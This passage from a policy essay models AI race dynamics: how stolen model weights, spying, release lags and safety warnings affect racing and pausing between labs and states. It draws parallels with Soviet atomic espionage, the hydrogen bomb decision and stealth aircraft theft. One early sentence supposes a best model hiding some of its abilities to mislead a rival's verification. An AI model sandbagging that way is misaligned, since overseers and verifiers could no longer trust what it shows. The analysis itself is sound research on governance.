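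It is hard to prove that the interface leads to the developer's best model. A developer might connect the rival to an older one, or have the best model hide some of its abilities. The participant who wanted nations to see each other's models thought interface access would provide much of the same benefit if someone could solve this problem, but his gut feeling was that it would be hard to build confidence without leaking information. Another participant thought a good enough system was possible with considerable effort, and might even arise by default because of spies.

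In some ways, stolen weights are better evidence of the leader's capabilities than access through an interface. The thief can examine them for as long as it likes, and the leader can't secretly change the model to make it look weaker. But the thief still can't tell whether the leader has a newer model, and it might learn more from an interface to a newer model than from the weights of an old one.

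An agreement to pause also requires each side to have information about the other's models. If only the rival can see the leader's models, the leader may still race because it fears what the rival is hiding.

### When more knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Not all formal models of races support the idea that information calms competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster that ruins everyone.

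The model measures hostility with a number called enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's.

The following table applies their formulas to two teams.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2 | Risk of disaster when *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1 |
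|---|---|---|
| Nothing about any capability | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

When enmity is strong, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk from 33% to 42%. If teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the big risks, and a weak team wins only when its rival is also weak. If both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, including those between two strong teams. When enmity is weaker and cutting corners matters more, knowing the rival's capability can instead lower the risk, as the second column shows.

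In a race with full information, suppose the leader is Δ ahead and chooses a safety level of *s*. Its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, which gives the rival a payoff of roughly *s* − Δ. If the rival stays behind, its payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to Δ ÷ *e*, up to a maximum of 1, without making it worthwhile for the rival to overtake.

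If enmity is 1, a known theft that cuts the gap from 0.6 to 0.2 also cuts the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.2, which doubles the risk of disaster from 40% to 80%. If the theft goes undetected, the leader keeps its safety at 0.6, and the thief wins by setting its own just below 0.4, for a risk of about 60%. As in the game between two states, an undetected theft is more dangerous than no theft and a known theft is more dangerous still, but the leader does worst when it doesn't know about the theft.

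Companies might also abandon earlier promises once they learned who was ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to Armstrong and colleagues' model a pledge that the winner will give a share of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less painful and so reduces enmity. The paper finds that firms would rarely want to withdraw from the pledge after learning each other's capabilities. In this model, a pledge that halved enmity would fully offset a theft that halved the gap, since the leader's safety depends on the ratio of the gap to enmity.

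### When luck can decide the winner

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu and colleagues changed this assumption so that a higher score only makes a state more likely to win. How much more likely depends on a number they call decisiveness, *m*. If *m* is 6, a state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the higher-scoring state's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the older model.

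In one model of a race between states, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness (*m*) is high. With enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging up to 1.44, the threshold is an *m* of about 6. Below that, states are safer when they know their rivals' capabilities.

The results differ because a state gains more from cutting corners in a close race when the slightest edge decides the winner. Two states that know they are level will then each give up nearly all their safety to get that edge. When luck also matters, the same sacrifice only slightly improves a state's chance of winning, so it justifies less risk. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' game, two states that know they are level will each choose a safety level of 2 ÷ (*m* × *e*), where *e* is enmity and *m* is higher when luck matters less. With enmity at 0.9, the risk of disaster is about 63%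 if *m* is 6, 26% if *m* is 3, and zero if *m* is about 2.2. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk for the same tie is 100%.

As decisiveness falls and luck matters more, the risk from races known to be close drops quickly. The risk from laggards who don't know their rival's strength falls much more slowly and stays high, because a weak state in that position may still gamble, as the Americans arguably did in the missile race.

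Theft might make a race more decisive as well as closer. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology improves on an existing one than when researchers are still searching for something that works. A lab with a stolen frontier model has an existing system to improve. If the remaining steps to a decisive capability are well understood, a small lead matters more, and knowing that the rival is close is more dangerous. Stealing a model several breakthroughs short of that capability should matter less.

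### How long a model can stay hidden

Companies keep their newest models private, sometimes for months, so it is hard to know whether a rival is keeping a promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh add this secrecy to their game, in which two companies can race or pace themselves along a safety threshold. Each company's internal model stays hidden for a fixed lag, *T*, and only then goes on sale, earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival.

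The companies start at the same level. Each plans to keep pacing as long as everything it has seen from the other looks like pacing, and to race otherwise. A company that secretly starts racing therefore gets a head start before its rival reacts. If it can advance at speed 1, the threshold moves at speed *g*, and the rival takes time *T* to react, the head start is (1 − *g*) × *T*.

With the same numbers as before (α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = ½ and a constant hazard of 0.9), pacing is worth 0.4. The value of secretly racing has two parts, one for the time when the rival is still pacing and one for the time after it finds out:

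value of secret racing = (1 − e^(−2.4*T*)) ÷ 2.4 + e^(−2.4*T*) ÷ 2.9

The 2.4 is the discount rate minus the cheater's own profit growth, plus the effect of a pacing rival and the hazard (3 − 2 + 0.5 + 0.9). When the rival races, its effect rises from 0.5 to 1, and the total becomes 2.9. The formula simplifies to 0.4167 − 0.0718 × e^(−2.4*T*), which equals 0.4 when *T* is about 0.61. Secret racing is worth 0.395 with a lag of 0.5, so the companies keep pacing, but it is worth 0.403 with a lag of 0.7, so each would rather cheat.

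The longest workable lag depends heavily on the hazard. The last column assumes, as earlier, that one unit of time is two years.

| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag (time units) | Longest lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 15 |

Below a hazard of 0.5, no lag is short enough for pacing to work. At 1 or above, pacing can hold however long the lag is, because the danger alone deters cheating. The lag lengths in months are only as realistic as the model's other numbers. As in the basic game, racing together also remains stable, however short the lag.

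Spying could shorten the lag. Suppose models normally stay hidden for 0.7 units, but the rival's spies can see the leader's models after 0.5. If the leader knows about the spies, it has no reason to race in secret. If it doesn't know, it will expect 0.7 units of secrecy and cheat. The rival can still hide its own models for 0.7 units, so it has a reason to cheat unless the leader has spies too.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest a more open solution, in which embedded evaluators like those in Amodei's plan would report on models before release. This would work only between companies that both admitted evaluators, and a foreign lab that steals models is unlikely to be among the first to admit them.

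### What a leader reveals when it explains a pause

A developer that pauses for safety reasons will probably want to explain why, and evidence that its model is dangerous also suggests that the model is very capable. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that has found a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish the evidence. A warning helps others defend themselves, but it also lets a rival infer that the lab has made progress. The rival then decides whether to speed up its next investment.

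Suppose 60% of labs with such a finding are advanced, and the rival speeds up only if it thinks the chance that this lab is advanced is at least 50%. Suppose also that an advanced lab loses twice as much from a rival's speed-up as a less advanced one does, and that publishing a warning is worth half of the advanced lab's loss. In Ding's model, the rival speeds up after a quarter of all warnings, and advanced labs publish warnings only two-thirds as often as less advanced ones. If the rival sped up every time, so many advanced labs would stay quiet that a warning would no longer signal progress worth chasing.

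Rivals react to news of progress. Ding points out that OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. The effect of safety warnings is harder to establish. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its own cybersecurity access programme, but it had been running that programme since February, and it is unclear from public records whether Anthropic's warning prompted the expansion.

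A theft changes what a rival learns from the leader's warning. A rival with a recent checkpoint already knows much of what the warning would reveal about progress, so it mainly learns that the danger is real. That should make it less keen to speed up. But Ding assumes that the leader's advantage is small enough for the rival to contest. If the advantage were insurmountable, news of progress would discourage the rival. A theft that brings the rival within reach could therefore make the leader's later warnings more likely to provoke a race, particularly warnings about models much newer than the stolen one.

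### Why stealing a model is more than monitoring

Emery-Xu and colleagues note that their public-information case could describe a world where espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. This fits spies who only report what they see. Spies who steal a model also narrow the gap with the leader, which can undo any benefit from better information.

The two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues can separate the effect of seeing a rival's capabilities from the effect of a smaller gap. When enmity is 1, letting the teams see each other's capabilities raises the risk of disaster from 33% to 42%. If a theft also halves the gap between them, the risk rises to 67%. When enmity is 0.5, seeing each other's capabilities lowers the risk from 56% to 42%, but halving the gap as well raises it to 67%. The smaller gap causes most of the increase in the first case and more than cancels the benefit of openness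 in the second.

In the model in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A theft that let it catch up could therefore lead it to use the technology, while a spy's report on the leader's progress wouldn't.

Theft may also prevent a deal between the leader and a laggard. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a laggard can sometimes agree not to pursue a dangerous technology in return for the leader's other discoveries. A laggard that can steal those discoveries has less reason to agree.

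Emery-Xu and colleagues find a further danger when the eventual loser can also cause a disaster, for example by testing an unsafe system during the race. Each side then benefits less from its own caution and becomes less careful. A stolen frontier model would give a lagging developer a dangerous system to test much earlier than it could build one.

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, theft can instead help sustain pacing, because a rival that can take the leader's models removes the reward for racing in secret. If the rival steals the leader's newest model and draws level as soon as it discovers cheating, the longest lag at which pacing holds rises from 0.61 to about 1.06 units. Stealing an older checkpoint would remove only part of the leader's head start, so the lag would rise by less. The benefit depends on the leader knowing that the rival can steal from it.

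A government can spy on a developer without taking its models. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a list of possible AI policies that includes using espionage to learn what private companies are doing, as well as making weights and algorithmic secrets hard to steal. These two policies are compatible, because a spy who reports a model's test results tells a government how far behind it is without giving it a model to run.

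## The atomic bomb: stolen designs and the decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Early in the cold war, the United States faced the choice that these models describe. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of the same type. The United States then had to decide whether to build the next weapon, the hydrogen bomb, or hold back. It went ahead, mainly because of the Soviet test. President Truman learned of the theft only after he had decided, but the news helped speed up the work.

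### What the spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, worked from 1944 to 1946 in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first American atomic bombs. He had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1942, according to MI5's short history *Klaus Fuchs*. In 1945 he gave his courier, Harry Gold, a description of the plutonium bomb. He also passed on detailed information about the hydrogen bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum, although nobody at Los Alamos yet knew how to build one.

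Like Fuchs, Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets information about the plutonium bomb. The UK Government's *What's the context* (2020) notes that the full scale of Soviet espionage took many years to emerge.

In the plutonium bomb, ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction runs through it. The first Soviet bomb worked this way and yielded about 22 kilotons. According to a history on the Lynceans website, the bomb "may have been very similar" to the one that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Soviet physicists also had a lighter design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but the American design had already worked, so it was the safer choice for a first attempt.

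The Soviet bomb was therefore roughly comparable to a lagging checkpoint. Its design was the most advanced in the world when Fuchs passed it on, but four years old by the time the Soviets built a working bomb.

### How much time the theft saved

Most estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet bomb project are between one and two years. Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on the first Soviet bomb, gave that range as an upper limit in an interview in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). He had an obvious reason to play down the spies' contribution. But Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, also said one to two years in November 1950, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The figures may agree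 partly because people have kept repeating the early guesses.

The first Soviet atomic test came four years and six weeks after the first American one. If the theft saved the Soviets between six months and two years, the American lead would otherwise have been about four and a half to six years, so the theft cut the lead by between a tenth and a third.

The theft saved no more than that partly because the Soviets could already do much of the work. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that a RAND study found the Soviets had started atomic research at about the same time as the Americans and continued it during most of the war. RAND based this largely on Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress. In the 1990s, when former intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, the Soviet scientists published secret records to show what they had done themselves. The scientists accepted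 that the spies had saved them from false trails, but said that the stolen information left many questions for them to answer.

The other reason was that, as Flerov pointed out, the Soviets still had to make the explosives, reactors and plutonium at home, whatever the spies told them.

### What American intelligence expected

American analysts expected the Soviets to take much longer to build a bomb. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces a forecast that gave mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. Analysts were still giving those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the test, according to a history published by the CIA. Some repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the test, as Burr notes in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test,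 September 1949*.

The date judged most probable for the first Soviet atomic bomb was nearly four years too late. The theft saved the Soviets two years at most, so it can explain only about half of the error. The rest came from underestimating what they could do on their own.

The analysts had little evidence except about materials. A July 1949 estimate, published by the National Security Archive, put Soviet stocks of uranium oxide at between 1,325 and 2,150 tons. It also mentioned a newly completed plant that appeared to be for extracting plutonium, though the analysts weren't sure of this interpretation. Someone who judges a rival AI lab by its chip supply could make a similar mistake, because the chips don't show what the lab knows.

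At the end of the war, most American atomic scientists had guessed, more accurately, that the Soviets would need four or five years to build a bomb. By 1949 many officials had forgotten that estimate or had never heard of it, so the Soviet test came as a shock.

### The advice against a crash programme

An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb, then called the "Super", uses an atomic bomb to set off a second reaction that joins light atoms. Its power has no upper limit, since its makers can always add more fuel.

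Los Alamos had studied the hydrogen bomb since the war without giving it high priority. On 5 October 1949, less than two weeks after Truman announced the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an effort comparable to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs. The physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence soon lobbied for the same thing.

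The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, who met on 29 and 30 October under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The committee unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb (General Advisory Committee, 1949). It thought such an effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but that only a full test could show whether a design worked.

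The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to develop the weapon. They argued that American work on it wouldn't deter the Soviets from building one, and that if the Soviets used one, the United States could reply with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

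The committee's proposal, like the version of pacing that IFP proposed in 2026, would have moved effort away from the most dangerous line of work while the rest continued. The same report asked for more atomic weapons for battlefield use and recommended urgent studies of how to produce more uranium and plutonium.

According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, by the physicist Herbert York, the advisers also thought American nuclear technology was far enough ahead that the country could safely hold back even if the Soviets did not.

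The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with the advisers about the winner's advantage. They thought it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have a hydrogen bomb when the United States didn't. The United States could accept coming second for a while if the advisers were right that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation, but not if the Joint Chiefs were right.

### What the dates show

| Date | Event |
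|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces the Soviet test |
| 5 October 1949 | Strauss proposes an all-out hydrogen bomb programme |
| 30 October 1949 | The advisers recommend against it |
| 19 January 1950 | Truman has accepted the Joint Chiefs' case for going ahead |
| 27 January 1950 | Fuchs confesses |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman approves work on the hydrogen bomb and announces it |
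| 1 February 1950 | Truman learns about Fuchs |
| 3 February 1950 | The Atomic Energy Commission issues a statement on Fuchs |
| 10 March 1950 | Truman secretly orders preparations for production |

The documents link the start of the debate to the Soviet test. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that it had been reviewing its whole programme since news of the explosion and had recently paid particular attention to the Super.

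Truman made his decision in a seven-minute meeting. McGeorge Bundy, later national security adviser to two presidents, described it in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case the United States had no choice. Bundy thought Fuchs's confession came too late to influence Truman, but that it would have mattered more if Truman had been leaning against building the bomb.

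British and American investigators had suspected Fuchs for months. Codebreakers linked him to wartime Soviet cables in August 1949, and MI5 began investigating him in September. York later claimed that three of Truman's senior advisers knew about the case on the day of the decision. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), a history of the hydrogen bomb debate, found no evidence from the time to support this and considerable evidence against it. Even if York was right, Truman had already been persuaded by 19 January, eight days before Fuchs confessed.

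The spying may still have influenced the decision indirectly by bringing the Soviet test forward. Without the spying, the test might have come in 1950 or 1951, possibly after the Korean War began in June 1950. In that case, American leaders would have debated the hydrogen bomb while fighting Soviet allies, which would probably have made them even less likely to hold back. The theft may therefore have changed the date of the decision more than its outcome.

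Burr adds that the Soviets had kept their programme secret to try to avoid a large American military build-up. Even after Truman's announcement, they did not admit testing a weapon. In April 1950 American officials produced NSC 68, a strategy paper that called for massive military spending, partly in response to the Soviet bomb. A thief may have good reason to hide what it can do with a stolen design, since the leader may race harder after finding out.

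### What changed when the theft became known

Fuchs's confession had more effect on Truman's order of 10 March. In January Truman had approved the work without deciding how much to spend on it. In March he agreed to prepare for production before scientists knew whether a hydrogen bomb was possible. Galison and Bernstein conclude that fear of what Fuchs had given away helped push him to do this, along with a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve.

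That fear was probably exaggerated. Some newspapers reported that Fuchs had handed over the secret of the hydrogen bomb, and Senator Millard Tydings said Fuchs might have saved the Soviets a year or more. Oppenheimer told officials on 27 February that if the Soviets had made any progress with Fuchs's information, "they were marvelous indeed." Fuchs had left Los Alamos in 1946, five years before the Americans had a workable design for the hydrogen bomb.

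The Super, the hydrogen bomb design Fuchs knew about, turned out to be a dead end. In 1950 Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam calculated that its reaction would probably die out. In March 1951 Teller and Ulam proposed using an atomic bomb to compress the fuel instead of just heating it, which became the basis of the weapon. If the Soviets had only Fuchs's information about the Super, they had stolen an approach that the United States would soon abandon. A stolen checkpoint could likewise be of little help if the next advance depends on a different kind of model.

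American officials still worried about what Fuchs had told the Soviets. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* (1952) to correct a widespread impression that the Soviets might have reached a usable hydrogen bomb by straightforward development from Fuchs's information. That December, a month after the first American hydrogen explosion, Strauss was still citing Fuchs when he warned Congress's atomic energy committee that the United States might have no lead. A leader may race because of what it thinks a rival has stolen, as in the earlier example of a wrongly feared theft.

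The public reacted differently. In a poll taken around the time of Truman's announcement, Americans were almost evenly divided on whether to seek international control before going ahead. By March, after newspapers had reported the Fuchs case, 68% favoured seeking control first and 23% opposed it, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. Galison and Bernstein don't say how much the case contributed to the shift.

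The confession did not persuade many scientists to join the project either. Teller used it in an appeal for physicists to return to weapons work, and Strauss planned to show parts of it to Bethe. Bethe still refused to join. He agreed to consult only after the Korean War began, and joined fully after Teller and Ulam's idea made the weapon look feasible. The one reason he had always accepted for building it was that the Soviets might do so first.

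The early rush to build the hydrogen bomb also competed with work on atomic bombs. In the autumn of 1950, Oppenheimer's committee complained of this interference, and Dean told Congress that making one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up 100 to 150 atomic bombs.

In this case, officials treated theft as a reason to build the hydrogen bomb sooner. Nobody in Bundy's account argued that the bomb would be pointless because the Soviets would just steal it.

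### The 1952 proposal to postpone the test

The last serious attempt to prevent the hydrogen bomb came shortly before its first test. In the spring of 1952 the State Department set up a disarmament panel whose members included Oppenheimer, Allen Dulles of the CIA and Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military research during World War II. Bundy was the panel's secretary.

At a meeting on 6 May, Bush suggested that the United States promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same, according to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952). No inspectors would have to enter Soviet territory, and the Americans would find out whether the Soviets kept their word. Bush offered this as an illustration rather than a firm plan. John Ferguson, a State Department official, objected that it would undermine the American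 position that disarmament had to begin with disclosure and verification.

The panel heard conflicting advice in June. The minutes, which Bundy sent to Dulles (Bundy, 1952, *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy*), do not name the guests. An expert on the Soviet Union saw no reason to delay larger weapons, because he was sure the Soviets would build them anyway. A scientific expert thought American success would be a great stimulus to the Soviets, who might not go ahead without it.

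The guests also discussed how strict an agreement would have to be. Around 1947, the prospect of a dozen hidden atomic bombs had seemed enough to rule out any disarmament plan. By 1952 both sides expected to have large stocks, so a country would gain little by hiding a few bombs, which would no longer decide a war. The guests thought that a few hundred inspectors could detect any major secret effort if a much more thorough inspection came first.

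By September the panel was arguing that the United States should postpone its first full test, planned for the autumn, and seek an agreement to ban all such tests. The proposal found no support in Washington. Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the military wanted the weapon, and the work had too much momentum. The United States carried out the test on 1 November 1952, three days before the presidential election.

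The two histories disagree about whether Truman wanted a shorter delay. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to postpone the test until after the election to keep it out of the campaign, but advisers told him that even a brief delay would be too wasteful. Bundy writes that Truman thought such a delay would let politics interfere with national security. In either case, nobody asked him to delay the test to seek a ban.

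### Whether the United States could have waited

In his 1982 essay, Bundy argued that the United States missed a chance in 1949 to propose a ban on hydrogen bomb tests, along the lines that Fermi and Rabi suggested. Each side could have continued theoretical research, and the methods that detected the Soviet atomic test would have exposed any cheating. But the ban had to come before anyone had tested the weapon, and nobody presented the idea to Truman as an option.

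Bundy blamed secrecy, distrust of the Soviet Union and hostility between the two camps of advisers. He still thought Truman had made the right decision on the evidence before him, and did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. There is no evidence that the Soviets hesitated to start their own programme. Bundy was also writing with hindsight and had worked on the panel's staff, so he may have been inclined to think the opportunity was real.

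He relied on York's comparison of the two countries' tests. York concluded that even if the United States had done nothing until the first Soviet test of a weapon of this type, in August 1953, it could still have developed its own in time to keep roughly level with the Soviet Union. The dates broadly support York. The first American explosion came 33 months after Truman's decision. At the same pace, a program started in August 1953 would have led to a test in May 1956, about six months after the Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

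A six-month lag might have been tolerable, since the United States had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union. In November 1952 it also tested an atomic bomb about 40 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some of the new bomb's designers had seen it as a possible substitute for the hydrogen bomb. Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that any president who held back alone would have suffered very heavy political damage if the Soviets had then appeared to make a breakthrough.

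The comparison may overstate how far behind the United States would have been, because its own tests may have helped the Soviets. According to a 2025 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, debris from the first American hydrogen explosion may have revealed that the fuel had been strongly compressed, the essential secret of the design. The article also reports that Britain learned this secret from the debris of a Soviet test in 1955. If the Soviets learned it the same way from the American test, the secret leaked without a spy. Not testing the bomb would have kept that information from them, much as a developer that doesn't release its next model prevents rivals from distilling it.

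### The testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961

President Eisenhower considered a joint halt to nuclear tests in 1954, after fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Strauss, the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs opposed the idea, and Eisenhower reluctantly gave it up.

The argument returned later in the decade, as public concern about fallout grew. Strauss and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States had to keep testing to maintain its superiority, according to the National Security Archive. Some of Eisenhower's scientific advisers disagreed. Rabi, who had signed the 1949 minority opinion, argued in 1957 that a halt to testing would preserve the American advantage, because the Soviets needed tests to catch up.

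Either argument could be right, depending on what the rival can do during a halt. If it needs tests to improve its weapons and can't hide them, a joint halt keeps the gap the same. If it can make progress by other means or test in secret, the gap may close. The advisers' argument also depends on the Soviets stopping, so it doesn't support a halt by one side alone.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing by early November 1958, without a treaty or any system of inspection. The halt lasted until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a large series of tests that included the most powerful nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks later.

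The lead had survived in most respects, but the Soviets had prepared a major test series while both sides observed the halt. In October 1961 Glenn Seaborg, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, opposed a return to an uncontrolled moratorium, according to the State Department's *October 1961*. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was asking President Kennedy to approve a comprehensive test programme.

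This example has little to do with theft, but any joint pause between AI developers would carry the same risk. A developer could stop training new models and still collect data, build data centres and plan its next training run. Monitors would have to watch those preparations as well as the training to know how quickly a rival could restart.

### What a stolen design still needs

Fuchs described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets about four years before they tested one. They spent that time finding uranium, building reactors, extracting plutonium and making the parts. In the formula for how long the leader can pause, *d* is the time a thief needs to use what it has stolen. Here *d* was about 50 months, so the United States kept a four-year lead even after the theft of its best design. The earlier AI example assumed that *d* was one month, in which case a thief that took the leader's newest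 weights would cut any longer lead to about a month.

Stolen weights are quicker to use than stolen bomb designs because they are the finished product. The thief needs enough suitable chips, but these are sold for many purposes and it may already own them, while nobody could buy plutonium. Computing power still limits the thief, somewhat as uranium limited the Soviets, but the first working copy could come almost at once. A stolen model may also help with research on the next model, whereas the Soviet copy of the plutonium bomb could not do research.

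A rival's progress would also be harder to detect than it was with the bomb. American aircraft collected radioactive debris from the Soviet test, which let Truman announce it within four weeks. A rival that runs a stolen model in its own data centre produces no such evidence, so a developer may have only suspicion to go on when it decides whether to pause. Bundy's proposed ban depended on each side being able to detect a test from outside the other's territory, and training or running a model produces no equivalent signal.

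Finally, the United States had a large stock of atomic bombs when it considered building the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's committee could argue against developing it because the atomic bombs would still deter an attack if the Soviets built a hydrogen bomb first. An AI developer's older models might not protect it from a rival with a decisive capability, particularly if the rival had already stolen them.

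## Stealth aircraft: stolen designs and the decision to stop building the F-22

Stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that make them hard for radar to detect. The United States led the world in building them, and spies for the Soviet bloc and later for China stole some American stealth secrets. In 2009 the US government decided to stop building its best stealth fighter, the F-22. The government defended the decision partly by forecasting that China would have no comparable aircraft by 2020, but China put one into service in 2017.

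The arguments about pausing rely on the claims that stolen designs close a gap and that a leader who feels far ahead will stop. This case gives each claim only weak support. Theft probably helped China but didn't bring it level with the United States. The United States stopped building the F-22 mainly to save money, and it continued with a newer stealth fighter.

### What the spies took

William Bell, a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft in California, had money problems after a divorce. His neighbour Marian Zacharski was a Polish intelligence agent posing as a salesman for a Polish machinery company. Bell photographed secret documents for him from late 1978 to April 1981. According to a CIA report reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), Bell received $110,000 for more than 20 highly classified reports.

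According to The Wall Street Journal's *Convicted Spy Gave Polish Agent Details of Stealth, B1 Bombers and F15* (1982), the documents covered a "quiet" radar meant for the stealth bomber, among other weapons. The CIA thought the documents would save Poland and the Soviet Union hundreds of millions of dollars in research. Bell, the spy, pleaded guilty and got eight years in prison, and Zacharski, the Polish agent, got a life sentence.

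Noshir Gowadia, who left Northrop in 1986, had worked there on the engines and stealth features of the B-2 bomber. Between July 2003 and June 2005 he went to China six times to help design an exhaust nozzle that would hide a cruise missile from heat-seeking weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*. China paid him at least $110,000. In August 2010 a jury convicted him of espionage and other crimes, including passing on classified information about how far away a heat-seeking missile could lock on to a B-2.

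Hackers could take far more than an engineer could carry. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) reports that Chinese hackers broke into Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and stole about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters.

Sandboxx's *The man who stole America's stealth fighter secrets for China*, a popular account, describes the theft of several terabytes of data on the F-35, the stealth fighter that followed the F-22. The thieves encrypted the data as they took it, so officials found it hard to tell exactly what had been stolen. After a break-in, an AI developer could likewise know that someone had stolen files but not whether a model was among them.

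The best-documented hacking case involves Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aviation trade. From October 2008 to 2014 he told two hackers in China which files to steal from American companies, and he translated some of what they stole. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted targeting Boeing's files on the C-17, a military transport aircraft. He pleaded guilty in March 2016 and received a 46-month sentence that July.

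Segal reports in *After a Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Hacking, What's Next* that the hackers took data on the F-22 and F-35, as well as some 630,000 files on the C-17. The agreed facts don't name the F-22 or the F-35. Su wrote in an email that the F-35 material would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders", but he was trying to sell the data, so he had a reason to exaggerate its value.

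Gilli and Gilli also state that China obtained an F-117, an older American stealth aircraft, after it came down in Serbia in 1999. No court has examined this claim, as courts did in the other cases. If the claim is true, the F-117 is the closest parallel among these cases to a stolen older AI model, because it had been in use for years by then, although China would have obtained only a wreck.

### What the Soviet Union gained

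In the 1980s the US government obtained Soviet estimates of the value of Western technology. According to one, published in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar had saved about five years in developing the next generation of Soviet fighter radars.

Yet the Soviets still took about as long to field a new weapon. They mostly used the help to build better weapons and to start other projects. Similarly, a stolen model could make the rival's next model much better than it would otherwise have been, without making it arrive any sooner.

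These estimates are open to doubt. The Defense Department acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate the savings, and it was itself campaigning for tighter controls on technology.

It also thought the Soviets couldn't stop relying on Western technology in the near future without letting the gap widen. They had to follow the direction that Western designers chose. This resembles the view that Chinese AI labs keep pace largely by copying.

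Copying chips was also becoming harder. The Soviets had reproduced an early Intel processor so faithfully that they kept part of its product number. To copy newer chips, they would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and work out how they fitted together, so the Defense Department expected the gap in microelectronics to widen.

### Why stolen designs are not enough

Gilli and Gilli make a similar argument about modern weapons in general. They argue that copying is cheaper and faster than inventing only if the copier can easily build up the necessary industry and the inventor's know-how spreads easily. Both conditions held a century ago. After Britain launched the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, Germany matched it within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design.

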